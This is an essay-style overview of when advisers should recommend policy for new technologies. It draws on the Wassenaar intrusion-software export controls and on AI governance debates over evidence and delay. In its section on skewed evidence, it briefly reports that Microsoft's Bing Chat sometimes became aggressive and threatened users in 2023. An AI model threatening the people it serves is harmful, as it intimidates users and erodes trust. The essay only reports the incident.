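# Premature policy recommendations for emerging technologies

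## What a premature policy recommendation is

A premature policy recommendation is advice to adopt a policy, given before anyone has done the analysis that could show the policy to be harmful. Governments that write rules for a new technology rely on advice from academics, think tanks, campaign groups and the companies that make it, and much of that advice arrives before the technology is widely used. People who advise on artificial intelligence disagree about how common premature recommendations are, how much harm they do, and whether withholding them does more. Most of the cases with a known outcome involve older technologies, such as hacking tools.

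### The export controls on intrusion software

Thirty-three states set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, and it had 41 members by 2013. It keeps a common list of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree changes to the list by consensus at a plenary meeting each December, and each then writes them into its own law. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that the arrangement cannot bind its members and that an export control requires a firm to get a government licence before it sells abroad, rather than banning the sale.

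The 2013 controls grew out of the Arab uprisings, when documents from the fallen governments revealed details of the trade in surveillance tools. *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance* (Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner, 2014) names Assad's Syria as a buyer and cites a newspaper estimate that annual sales rose from almost nothing in 2001 to about $5 billion a decade later. Campaigners, including the British group Privacy International, pressed governments for two years to act. According to Privacy International (IFEX, 2013), the British government proposed a control on malware and rootkits, which police and spy agencies can use to take over a phone and copy its contents. The French government proposed a separate control on systems that analyse traffic on national internet backbones. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted both at their plenary in Vienna on 3–4 December 2013. They explained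 in a public statement that such tools can harm international and regional security (reprinted in Wassenaar Arrangement, 2015).

The trouble lay in the British half, which defined "intrusion software" by what the code does. The term covered any software specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that then either extracts or alters data, or diverts a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. Both commercial spyware and proofs of concept fit that description. A proof of concept is a small program that a security researcher writes to show that a flaw in, say, a browser is real, and sends to the browser's maker so that the maker can fix it. The two kinds of program differ in their purpose and in whether the computer's owner consents, but the definition included neither criterion. The members controlled the equipment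 and software for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, though not intrusion software itself. Hinck points out that the control on technology would still have covered proofs of concept and many other everyday tools of security research.

The United States took its first step towards putting this text into law on 20 May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published a draft rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the Bureau proposed to require a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The rule covered penetration-testing products, which firms use to probe networks for weaknesses, and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. The Bureau also asked the public whether the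 rule would hurt legitimate vulnerability research, although it had no duty to ask, because US law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the usual public comment period.

The draft rule drew almost 300 comments. According to the Bureau's later summary in the Federal Register, *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters said that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe their intended targets, that the rule would burden legitimate business with licence applications, and that the control on development technology could cripple research. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) attributes the protest to the technology sector, especially the security industry, but according to Hinck, human rights and internet freedom groups also opposed the draft. Instead of amending the draft, the US government went back to the other Wassenaar members to change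 the text it was based on.

The first US attempt to change the controls on intrusion software failed. Any change needs the agreement of every member, and according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the plenary of 6–8 December 2016 accepted some minor rewording but not the US requests. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2016 Outcomes* (2016) lists new controls on an explosive and on certain memory chips, but has no entry on intrusion software. The US got most of what it wanted a year later, at a plenary that the Embassy of India in Tokyo's *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) dates to 6–7 December 2017. Members narrowed the hardware and software entries to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software. They also exempted products that only deliver basic updates, and technology that people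 exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.

The Bureau published a new rule on 21 October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, after one postponement, and the Bureau issued the final version in the Federal Register (2022) on 26 May 2022. The rule allows most exports without an individual licence. One exception is when the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's authorisation. The rule therefore takes account of consent, which the 2013 definition had left out. The Bureau received twelve comments this time. One commenter argued that having to check researchers for government ties would discourage collaboration across borders, but the Bureau disagreed.

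The correction therefore took four years in Vienna, from the 2013 plenary to the December 2017 plenary, and a little over eight years from the 2013 decision to a working US rule. The need for consensus abroad cannot explain the last four years and more, because the United States already had its new text in December 2017. The campaigners also went eight years without the specific controls they had asked for in US law, although older encryption rules already covered many of the products.

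### What the case supports

The evidence is very uneven for three conclusions that readers could easily draw from this story: that the advice was wrong, that the policy was hard to undo and that the advisers lost their credibility.

The advice was wrong, at least in its wording. The best evidence is that the US government, which had joined the consensus in 2013, was promising by March 2016 to try to get the intrusion-software controls removed, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker that Hinck cites. The American draft was worse than the Vienna text, since it took away existing exemptions for commercially available software and offered none for research, but a government that blamed only its own draft would have amended it. A more serious gap in the evidence is that the commenters were forecasting, and nobody could check their forecasts in the United States because the draft never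 became law. Evidence of actual damage would have to come from the European Union, which has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015. The policy's aim fared better than its wording. The Bureau announced its 2021 rule under the title *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens*, which is close to what the campaigners had wanted.

The policy was harder to undo internationally than in the US. A two-month comment period and some angry letters were enough to stop the US draft. Changing the international text took two rounds of negotiation because any one of 41 governments could delay it.

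There is almost no evidence that the advisers lost credibility. In March 2016, at the height of the controversy, Maurer (2016), who co-wrote the 2014 report on surveillance exports, briefed the US Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitors human rights, on these controls. One invitation is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim. Some of the groups that had wanted controls also opposed the bad draft, which may have helped the advisers keep their credibility.

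### Premature, unlucky and interested advice

A recommendation is premature if the adviser makes it before checking it, even if the policy happens to work. Carefully checked advice can still fail. If the British drafters had shown their definition to people who write exploits and exempted disclosure, and some member state had then misread the text, their advice would have failed without being premature. When a policy fails, it is useful to ask whether a study that was feasible at the time would have found the problem.

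More analysis would almost certainly have changed the Wassenaar wording. Privacy International supported the controls, but about a week after the plenary it warned that the definition of intrusion software was too broad and could catch more products than intended. Nothing new had been learned about the technology in that week. Somebody could also have asked the Bureau's question about vulnerability research, which drew a clear answer in 2015, seventeen months earlier. Governments may have done more analysis in their closed working groups than they published, so calling the advice premature is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

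Advice distorted by self-interest fails for a different reason than premature advice does. An adviser who profits from a policy may already know its defects, so further study would not correct the advice. But self-interest doesn't necessarily make advice wrong. The security vendors Symantec and FireEye had an obvious stake in avoiding licence applications, and they supplied a good part of the analysis that the 2013 text had lacked.

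A *sign reversal* is a change in the verdict on a policy from beneficial to harmful, or the other way, when someone counts more considerations. Suppose a policy's benefit from stopping spyware sales to repressive governments is *b*, and its harm from slowing the repair of software flaws is *c*. An adviser who considers only the sales arrives at *b*, which is positive by construction. The full verdict is *b* − *c*, and studying *b* further won't show whether that is above or below zero. On this reading, the US government reversed its verdict on the 2013 wording once it considered *c*, and reversed it again for the 2017 wording, which reduced *c* while presumably keeping most of *b*.

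*Effective reversibility* is how far people can undo a policy and its effects in practice, as distinct from whether the law allows repeal. Wassenaar members could amend their list every December, so the control was formally about as reversible as a yearly budget. But the right to amend a policy is evidently a poor guide to how long an amendment takes. Researchers have tried to measure how long policies last in general.

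*Poisoning the well* means giving advice so poor or ill-timed that policymakers later discount other advisers on the same subject. Carrick Flynn raised this worry about AI policy in 2017. It is worse than an adviser losing his own reputation, because it harms people who had no part in the mistake. In the Wassenaar case, it would have meant officials refusing to listen to other human rights groups on surveillance exports.

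### Where someone can still catch the error

Advice becomes policy in steps, and an error gets harder to fix at each one. While an adviser is still studying the problem and drafting a measure, checking it takes a few conversations with the people it would cover. Once a government proposes the draft as its own, other parties review it and can reject it. Wassenaar's working groups discuss proposals on technical and policy grounds over a year, and the British definition got through them. After a proposal is adopted, an error is much harder to fix because a correction needs the same consensus as the original decision.

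National officials then turn the agreement into binding rules. In the United States, the error came to light at this stage, during a comment period that the Bureau chose to open. Had the Bureau relied on its exemption, the wording might not have had a real test until the rule was in force. Errors are hard to see by then, because if a researcher decides that sending a bug report abroad isn't worth the legal risk, outsiders can't tell that she found a flaw.

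In this sequence, the easy checks come early, when few people are paying attention, but the almost 300 commenters responded only after a draft rule threatened their work. An adviser who wants their objections sooner has to ask for them.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, other industries, investments and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and costly. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Collingridge had little hope that better forecasting would solve this. He focused instead on the difficulty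 of changing technologies later, and argued that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer options whose mistakes show up soon and cost little to fix.

The Collingridge dilemma gives advisers a reason to act before a technology becomes hard to change, and an equally good reason to distrust their own beliefs at that stage. Policies can also become hard to change. The Wassenaar definition, for example, was easiest to change in 2013, before anyone had tried to apply it.

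The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related problem called the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to preventable harm. Collingridge was concerned about losing the ability to control a technology, whereas the evidence dilemma would remain even if AI stayed easy to control, because harm could occur while studies are still under way.

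There are roughly three views on when advisers should recommend policy. Some think advisers should withhold concrete proposals until they have done the groundwork, because a bad rule may stay in force even after people know better. Others favor acting on incomplete evidence, because the technology can cause harm and become entrenched before the research is done. A third group would act now, but only through rules that governments can reverse, which works only if governments do reverse them when the evidence changes.

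## The case for waiting

Two arguments support delaying advice on how to govern a new technology. The argument from ignorance is that advisers don't yet know which policies would do good and should find out before recommending any. The burden-of-proof argument is that governments should not restrict a technology until they have strong evidence that it does harm. Both lead to fewer new rules in the short run, so people easily confuse them.

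### Advisers who do not know what to want

Carrick Flynn (2017) applied the argument from ignorance to AI in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn was then recruiting researchers for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and he wrote for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He told them that most people who wanted to work on AI policy could not contribute directly yet, however talented they were, because nobody knew what to ask governments for. He considered it an open question whether machine learning needed tighter or looser intellectual property law, and whether there should be a national AI lab or more government money for AI research. He also considered it open how governments should regulate autonomous weapons, and whether developers should have to pay for harm from AI accidents even if they took reasonable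 care (strict liability). He reported a wide consensus in his community that, apart from a few safe recommendations, it was too early to propose concrete policy.

Such questions are hard to answer one at a time because the answers depend on larger questions that nobody has stated clearly. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, gave the example that AI might improve step by step, as industrial technology did, or jump from roughly its present level to systems that outdo people at nearly everything. A policy could help in one of these futures and not in the other. Garfinkel wanted a list of scenarios good enough for researchers to say which ones a given policy would help in, and he thought the field did not have one yet.

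Flynn called this *disentanglement research*, which clarifies a field's concepts and questions before anyone can answer the concrete ones. His model was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A reply under the post adds Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics. Flynn expected disentanglement to produce questions that ordinary researchers could study. Their answers would give a strategic direction, and policy recommendations would follow.

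He preferred waiting to guessing because he expected mistakes to be hard to reverse. He wrote that it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one people have just lobbied for, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He gave no examples, and the Wassenaar controls are only a partial one, because the members had to narrow a definition rather than reverse a policy, and the campaigners could support the correction without giving up their aim. Suppose a group persuades a legislature to tighten copyright on the data that developers use to train AI, and then concludes that looser rules would have been better. It would have to argue against its own testimony, and probably against publishers who have begun to earn money from the tighter rule.

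Flynn thought a few recommendations would be good in almost any future. Governments should fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, Flynn suggested that they could fund joint government research projects in politically neutral countries. Most of these recommendations hold up under uncertainty because they leave the difficult part open. There was less agreement, for example, on how to avoid arms races. Miles Brundage, a researcher at the same institute, commented that arms races are probably bad but that nobody really knew the best way to avoid one. He worried that big new projects might leak information and politicise the subject, and suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who open themselves to inspection.

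Flynn wrote in an endnote that he had heard thoughtful people give at least minimally plausible arguments that several policies that look obviously good might be harmful: openness, antitrust law, government regulation, opposition to autonomous weapons and wide public attention to the problems of AI. He had also heard arguments that invasive surveillance, greater corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He stressed that the arguments were tentative and did not spell them out, but some are easy to reconstruct. For example, antitrust law keeps markets competitive, but it may also stop rival developers from agreeing to test their systems for longer before release.

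The endnote is weaker evidence than it looks, because a clever person can argue against almost any policy. An adviser needs to know how much weight the counter-argument deserves, and Flynn had no estimates of that. His list is still fair as the warning he intended, against relying on rules of thumb from other fields.

In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Brundage recommended research over advocacy because there were so few good proposals to advocate. He still considered the research urgent, because solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions are easier to settle before interests become entrenched, and AI could advance suddenly. Flynn also thought there might be only a very narrow window in which to mobilise large numbers of people. He advised his readers to gain skills and positions of influence while they waited,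 especially in the US federal government. The plan's weakness is that it depends on finishing the research before the window closes, which nobody could guarantee.

Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no reason given. His staff page at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Carrick Flynn*, shows that he later worked there on national security and AI policy, and its related content includes an item on multilateral export controls for chip-making. He may have decided that the time for concrete proposals had come, but this is a guess based on his career.

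### A foundation that could not choose its goals

The strategic picture was still unclear four years later. Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that the foundation had struggled since about 2015 to spend money on AI governance as fast as it wanted to. One reason was that its staff could not tell which "intermediate goals" were worth spending a lot of money on, or were "even net-positive". If they had known a goal was good, they could have funded more people pursuing it, including people who did not share the foundation's outlook.

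Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with people who had been in the field for years. He found very little consensus about which goals would do more good than harm, or about more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe. He thought there might even be less consensus than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the field and brought their own views.

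Muehlhauser's testimony deserves some weight, because a foundation with money to spend has a strong incentive to find something worth funding. But its scope is limited, because he judged goals by the standards of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. Estimating how a policy will affect a catastrophe decades away is much harder than estimating how it will affect telephone fraud with cloned voices next year. Someone could share all of his doubts and still recommend a law against the fraud.

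Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who published *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* under their forum names, sent the survey in October and November 2022 to 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and received 107 responses. They defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. An example from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines.

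The survey asked people how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 such goals, and what other goals they would suggest. It also asked for their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could manage the arrival of very powerful AI and end up with lasting good outcomes. Finally, it asked how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was and when transformative AI would arrive. An analyst can use those answers to check whether people who disagree about a goal also expect different futures, as Garfinkel's example would suggest.

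The authors left the results out of the public post. Until July 2023, readers had to request access to the folder that held them. MichaelA then opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the rules on sharing its contents. The answers can also establish only so much, because the authors chose whom to invite, fewer than half of those people replied, and asking about funding a goal is not quite the same as asking about passing a law.

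### What changed after ChatGPT

The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. In a later comment on the survey, one of its authors regretted this timing because events since then had "majorly changed the landscape" and opened various policy windows.

In April 2023, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, the kind of list he had lacked two years earlier. He proposed export controls on the most capable models, licences for developing them and for assembling large clusters of advanced chips, safety testing by independent auditors, incident reporting, and a way to shut down large clusters quickly in an emergency. He proposed these measures even though he thought that the United States generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation.

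Muehlhauser cautioned that none of the ideas had received sufficient scrutiny and that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail to implement immediately. He also saw many ways in which further analysis or actual use could show them to be harmful on balance.

Muehlhauser's list left several of Flynn's 2017 questions partly open. Flynn had asked about strict liability for accidents, and Muehlhauser proposed clarifying developers' liability without saying whether it should be strict. He wanted a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could work together on safety and security, but it would need careful drafting to be compatible with the ordinary aims of that law. He also favoured government funding for particular kinds of safety research, but warned that a programme that specifies the research too loosely can widen the gap between what AI systems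 can do and the methods for controlling and testing them. This warning bears on Flynn's robust recommendations, because it means that even a policy of funding safety research can do harm if the government writes it badly.

Muehlhauser said he was publishing because many people had asked him for policy ideas after recent AI advances. Flynn had wanted advisers to wait until the overall strategic picture was clear, but people asked for advice before it was.

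By July 2023, proposals were no longer scarce either, and somebody had compiled a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, sorts the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that prescribes policies. Flynn had expected roughly these stages to follow one another, but researchers were working on all of them at once.

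Experts also agreed on much by then, at least about what companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to judge 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 51 who responded, 98% agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, undergo outside audits and use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Average agreement across the practices was 85.2% and average disagreement 4.6%, according to *New Survey*, a summary by GovAI, the institute that ran the study.

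These figures and Muehlhauser's "very little consensus" concern different questions, so comparing them does not show that the field had made up its mind within two years. The respondents did not have to say whether a law should compel the practice, or whether AI progress should be faster or slower. A company that finds its risk assessments useless has wasted some effort and can stop. By mid-2023 there was therefore no longer a shortage of proposals, which had been Brundage's reason for putting research before advocacy, but there was still a shortage of proposals that somebody had checked.

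### Learning institutions from the inside

A commenter on Flynn's post doubted that theory was the right approach. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and people may learn how such organisations behave from experience rather than from reasoning from the outside. The commenter, who knew the medical establishment, wrote that if ten smart effective altruists drew up a tidy set of hypotheses about it, somebody with years of experience could refute them in minutes.

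The intrusion-software controls support this objection. Security researchers could see the flaw from their own work, and a better theory of international surveillance would not have revealed it.

Experience answers only some of Flynn's questions, however. An official who has run an export-control office knows how exporters will read a definition and how long a licence takes. But she has no special insight into whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely, one of the questions on which Muehlhauser found no consensus.

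Theoretical work had not settled such questions by 2021 either. Muehlhauser wrote that several people, including himself, had tried for years to clarify them, and that it was not clear whether the field understood its strategy much better as a result. He moved towards the commenter's view, advising that in most cases people who want to do this research should first gain experience in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Flynn had also asked for people with high-level experience in policy, diplomacy and defence. The objection is therefore a good reason for advisers to spend the wait differently, but it does not show that they should stop waiting.

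Another commenter raised an objection that is harder for Flynn to accommodate, asking whether it was reasonable to expect the research bottleneck to clear at all. The commenter suggested that advisers might do better to start iterating and learn from feedback. They compared foreseeing every pitfall of a policy to foreseeing every pitfall of an AI system's design, but thought policymakers had a better chance of correcting their mistakes, though they conceded that this could still be very hard or impossible. If some facts emerge only when a government tries a policy, advisers cannot learn them by waiting.

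How much a government can learn this way depends on what the policy is for. Side effects show up fairly fast, sometimes as soon as a government publishes a draft, as with the American rule on intrusion software. The main effect of a policy against rare catastrophes may not show up for decades, because in any year without a disaster, a licensing scheme that works looks the same as one that doesn't. The argument from ignorance is therefore strongest for such policies, where experts disagree about the forecast that determines whether the policy helps or harms, and weak where a few weeks of consultation would settle the matter.

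### Strong evidence for highly committal policy

The burden-of-proof argument became prominent in the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement by seventeen researchers, was published on 24 September, five days before the governor vetoed the bill. The researchers did not object to AI policy as such, but they wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence about the risks. In their view, significant legislation without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good.

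They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing technologies such as internet search engines. If an attacker succeeds with probability *p*₀ using a search engine and *p*₁ using an AI model, and success causes harm *H*, the marginal risk is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*. A chatbot that recites a public textbook on poisons adds little risk if the attacker already had the textbook, even if its output is alarming.

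How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. If each developer compares its new model with the models already on the market instead of with a search engine, every release can appear to add almost no risk while the total risk grows a great deal.

Bommasani and colleagues also criticised compute thresholds, which apply a rule to any AI model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act both used these thresholds, and the researchers said no solid evidence supported the chosen numbers. They recommended that developers disclose more about advanced models in the meantime, possibly in a public or government registry. They also wanted an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of actual harm.

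The group's most distinctive proposal was a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a large AI-enabled cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if evidence for one appeared. To build the blueprint, the group proposed classifying the risks, measuring the marginal risk of each, classifying the possible interventions, and then matching responses to conditions.

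Their principle does not specify which policies count as highly committal or how much evidence is enough. A supporter of SB 1047 could accept the principle and reply that the bill committed the state to little.

The standard, as Bommasani and colleagues worded it, also applies only to evidence of the risk and doesn't cover evidence of a rule's effects. The export controls on intrusion software would probably have met it, because the evidence that was missing was about what the controls would do, not about the surveillance trade. Bommasani and colleagues did say that policy should draw on knowledge of how to mitigate risks successfully, but a government that applied only their headline test would have made the same mistake.

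In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. If they are right, waiting is less risky because governments have time to observe harms and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They also argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Garfinkel described this problem in 2017. It connects the two arguments for waiting, because the effect of a policy depends on a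 forecast that experts dispute.

### Permission by default

Some defenders of the burden-of-proof argument would apply it to any technology. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argued that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and business models. In his view, anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that the invention will cause serious harm, and society can deal with most problems after they appear.

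Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a similar position on AI in a 2024 post quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). He wanted governments to keep the existing regulatory regime until they understood the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems, and he thought discussion of those risks still consisted largely of research questions and hypotheticals. Casado's firm invests in technology companies, which gives him an interest in the answer, but the seventeen researchers also demanded a comparison with existing systems.

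Bommasani and colleagues would still advise a government differently than he would. They wanted developers to disclose more before anyone had settled how large the risk was, partly because researchers need that information to measure it. A government that waits for the measurement before asking for the information may wait a long time, since the companies hold much of what the researchers would need.

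Critics suspect that calls for evidence serve mainly to postpone action. The newsletter Transformer observed that many people making these calls doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks, and it took the calls to imply that policy should not address such risks until more is known. That describes Casado's position reasonably well. It is less fair to Bommasani and colleagues, who expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and wanted early warnings in place as soon as possible. A broader objection, that the available evidence is biased and that delay has drawbacks, applies to both.

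### How the two arguments come apart

The argument from ignorance applies to advisers on every side. If nobody knows whether tighter or looser intellectual property law would be better, an adviser is no more justified in campaigning for looser law than for tighter law. Anyone who wants to abolish an existing safety rule needs to do the same groundwork as someone who wants to create one. The burden-of-proof argument favours existing law, so when a new technology has few rules of its own, a lack of knowledge benefits the companies that make it.

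They can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same proposal. Under Flynn's approach, the campaigners of 2013 should have waited until somebody had studied the definition of intrusion software, even though the evidence of harm from the trade was strong. Conversely, an engineer at an AI company who has seen a dangerous test result that she isn't allowed to publish may know exactly which rule she wants and have good grounds for it. The argument from ignorance gives her no reason to keep quiet, but a government that insists on public evidence would still reject her proposal.

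Advisers would also spend the waiting period differently under the two arguments. Flynn wanted most concrete proposals to wait until the strategic questions were clearer. Bommasani and colleagues called for a blueprint, which requires advisers to work out concrete responses early so that a government has one ready when the evidence arrives. Strong evidence of a risk would answer the burden-of-proof argument for that risk but not Flynn's argument, because a government can be certain that a danger is real and still choose a remedy that makes it worse.

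## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

While advisers wait for better evidence, other people keep making policy, and any harm that a good rule would have prevented continues. People who favour early action therefore want advisers to justify a delay as carefully as a proposal. Some also doubt that waiting produces much evidence, because the companies that hold it have little reason to share it.

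### A reply to Flynn

The forum user klevanoff set out much of this argument in a 2017 reply to Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. The user shared Flynn's worry that early mistakes are hard to correct, but thought that advisers might never be very confident of the answers and that costly further research might therefore not justify the wait.

Delay also does direct harm, and klevanoff gave the example of people who died before governments introduced sanitary standards. It also lets groups that care less about rigour and human welfare gain influence. Those groups may keep their advantage, because policymaking depends partly on informal networks in which people who are heard early tend to have more influence later. klevanoff, who claimed inside knowledge, pointed out that China had just released a national AI strategy and that think tanks in Washington were starting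 to hire for AI work. If AI strategists stayed silent, policymakers would still make policy, but with less careful thought.

Flynn worries that nobody knows whether a proposal's expected value is above zero. If klevanoff is right, it only has to be above the value of the policy that others would otherwise bring about, which is a lower bar when that policy would do net harm. This reasoning is easy to abuse, since anyone can imagine a worse policy than their own. An adviser who relies on this argument should be able to name a rival proposal with real support, and have some reason to think that hers would displace it.

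klevanoff gave no evidence that early participants keep their influence, but California has since supplied a little. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies in September 2026 to recommend how to require outside safety evaluators and an emergency shutdown mechanism. Both had been in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed two years earlier. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he was glad that his 2024 framework was still guiding policy. Wiener has an obvious interest in the credit, and the agencies might have arrived at the same measures without him. Still, the episode fits klevanoff's point that a public proposal gives supporters and critics something to work on long before it becomes law. A bad proposal could presumably last just as long.

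### Why the existing evidence is skewed

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a more systematic argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but they think a government that relies only on what researchers have already found will neglect whole classes of risk.

One reason to act before the evidence is complete is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them. Such a report would have helped researchers but not Microsoft's public relations.

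Researchers also tend to find what is easy to measure. They can easily spot a language model that makes harmful statements about an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the model may still describe that group in subtly worse terms. A record of past harm is also a poor guide to accidents that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues believe that these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

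The last source of skew is the researchers. They come mostly from a few countries and may overlook harms elsewhere, such as those that follow caste lines in India. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top twenty organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for or received funding from big technology companies.

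The argument is strongest on disclosure, because a missing report is a definite gap that a rule could fill. The measurement problem is less one-sided than proponents suggest, because many benefits of AI are also diffuse and hard to measure, and so are the harms of regulation. For example, the American draft of the Wassenaar controls might have stopped security researchers from sending some bug reports. An adviser who takes the skew seriously has to look harder for the side effects of both the technology and the rule.

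### Calls for evidence as a delaying tactic

Some industries have asked for more evidence in order to avoid regulation. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that companies used in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted biased science, publicised the doubts it raised, and then argued that it was too early to act. To show how alike such arguments sound, Casper and colleagues present three anonymous quotations and ask readers to guess their origin. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI regulation.

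They also found that five of the seventeen researchers who called for strong evidence in 2024 had business ties that their statement did not list. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. In October 2024 the researchers added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

The missing disclosures are a fair criticism, but the similarity of the quotations proves little, because honest and dishonest requests for evidence sound much alike. The tobacco companies acted in bad faith because they hid their own research confirming the harm. A better test of good faith is whether people who ask for evidence also support ways of collecting it. The seventeen researchers largely pass this test, since they also wanted developers to disclose more.

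### Rules that produce evidence

If companies hold much of the evidence, a government can require them to produce it. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what people may build, sell or do, from *process regulation*, which requires disclosure, testing or documentation. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

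"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes fifteen objectives that a government could adopt without first deciding which AI risk matters most. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks themselves and through independent outsiders, and monitor how people use the models after release. They would also document their computing resources and any procedure for shutting a model down, and report serious incidents. Other objectives include protecting whistleblowers and labeling AI-generated content.

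Requiring documentation would probably change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. A duty to keep records would remove that option. If courts could also compare competing developers' records, a company with unusually limited safety testing would have trouble defending itself.

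In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions against the list. The European Union had fully adopted nine objectives and partly adopted five. China and South Korea had each fully adopted three and partly adopted several more. The United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. Brazil had enacted none, although a pending bill covered six at least in part. None of the seven had given courts the power to compare developers' documents. The comparison covers only written rules, so a high count does not mean that companies complied or that anyone learned much from their reports.

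Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the duties would burden developers. They reply that documentation is usually far less burdensome than substantive limits, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. The second is that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation or liability. They grant that this happens, but point out that people would still have to decide to impose either one, and that if the new information persuades them to, evidence-based policy is working as it should.

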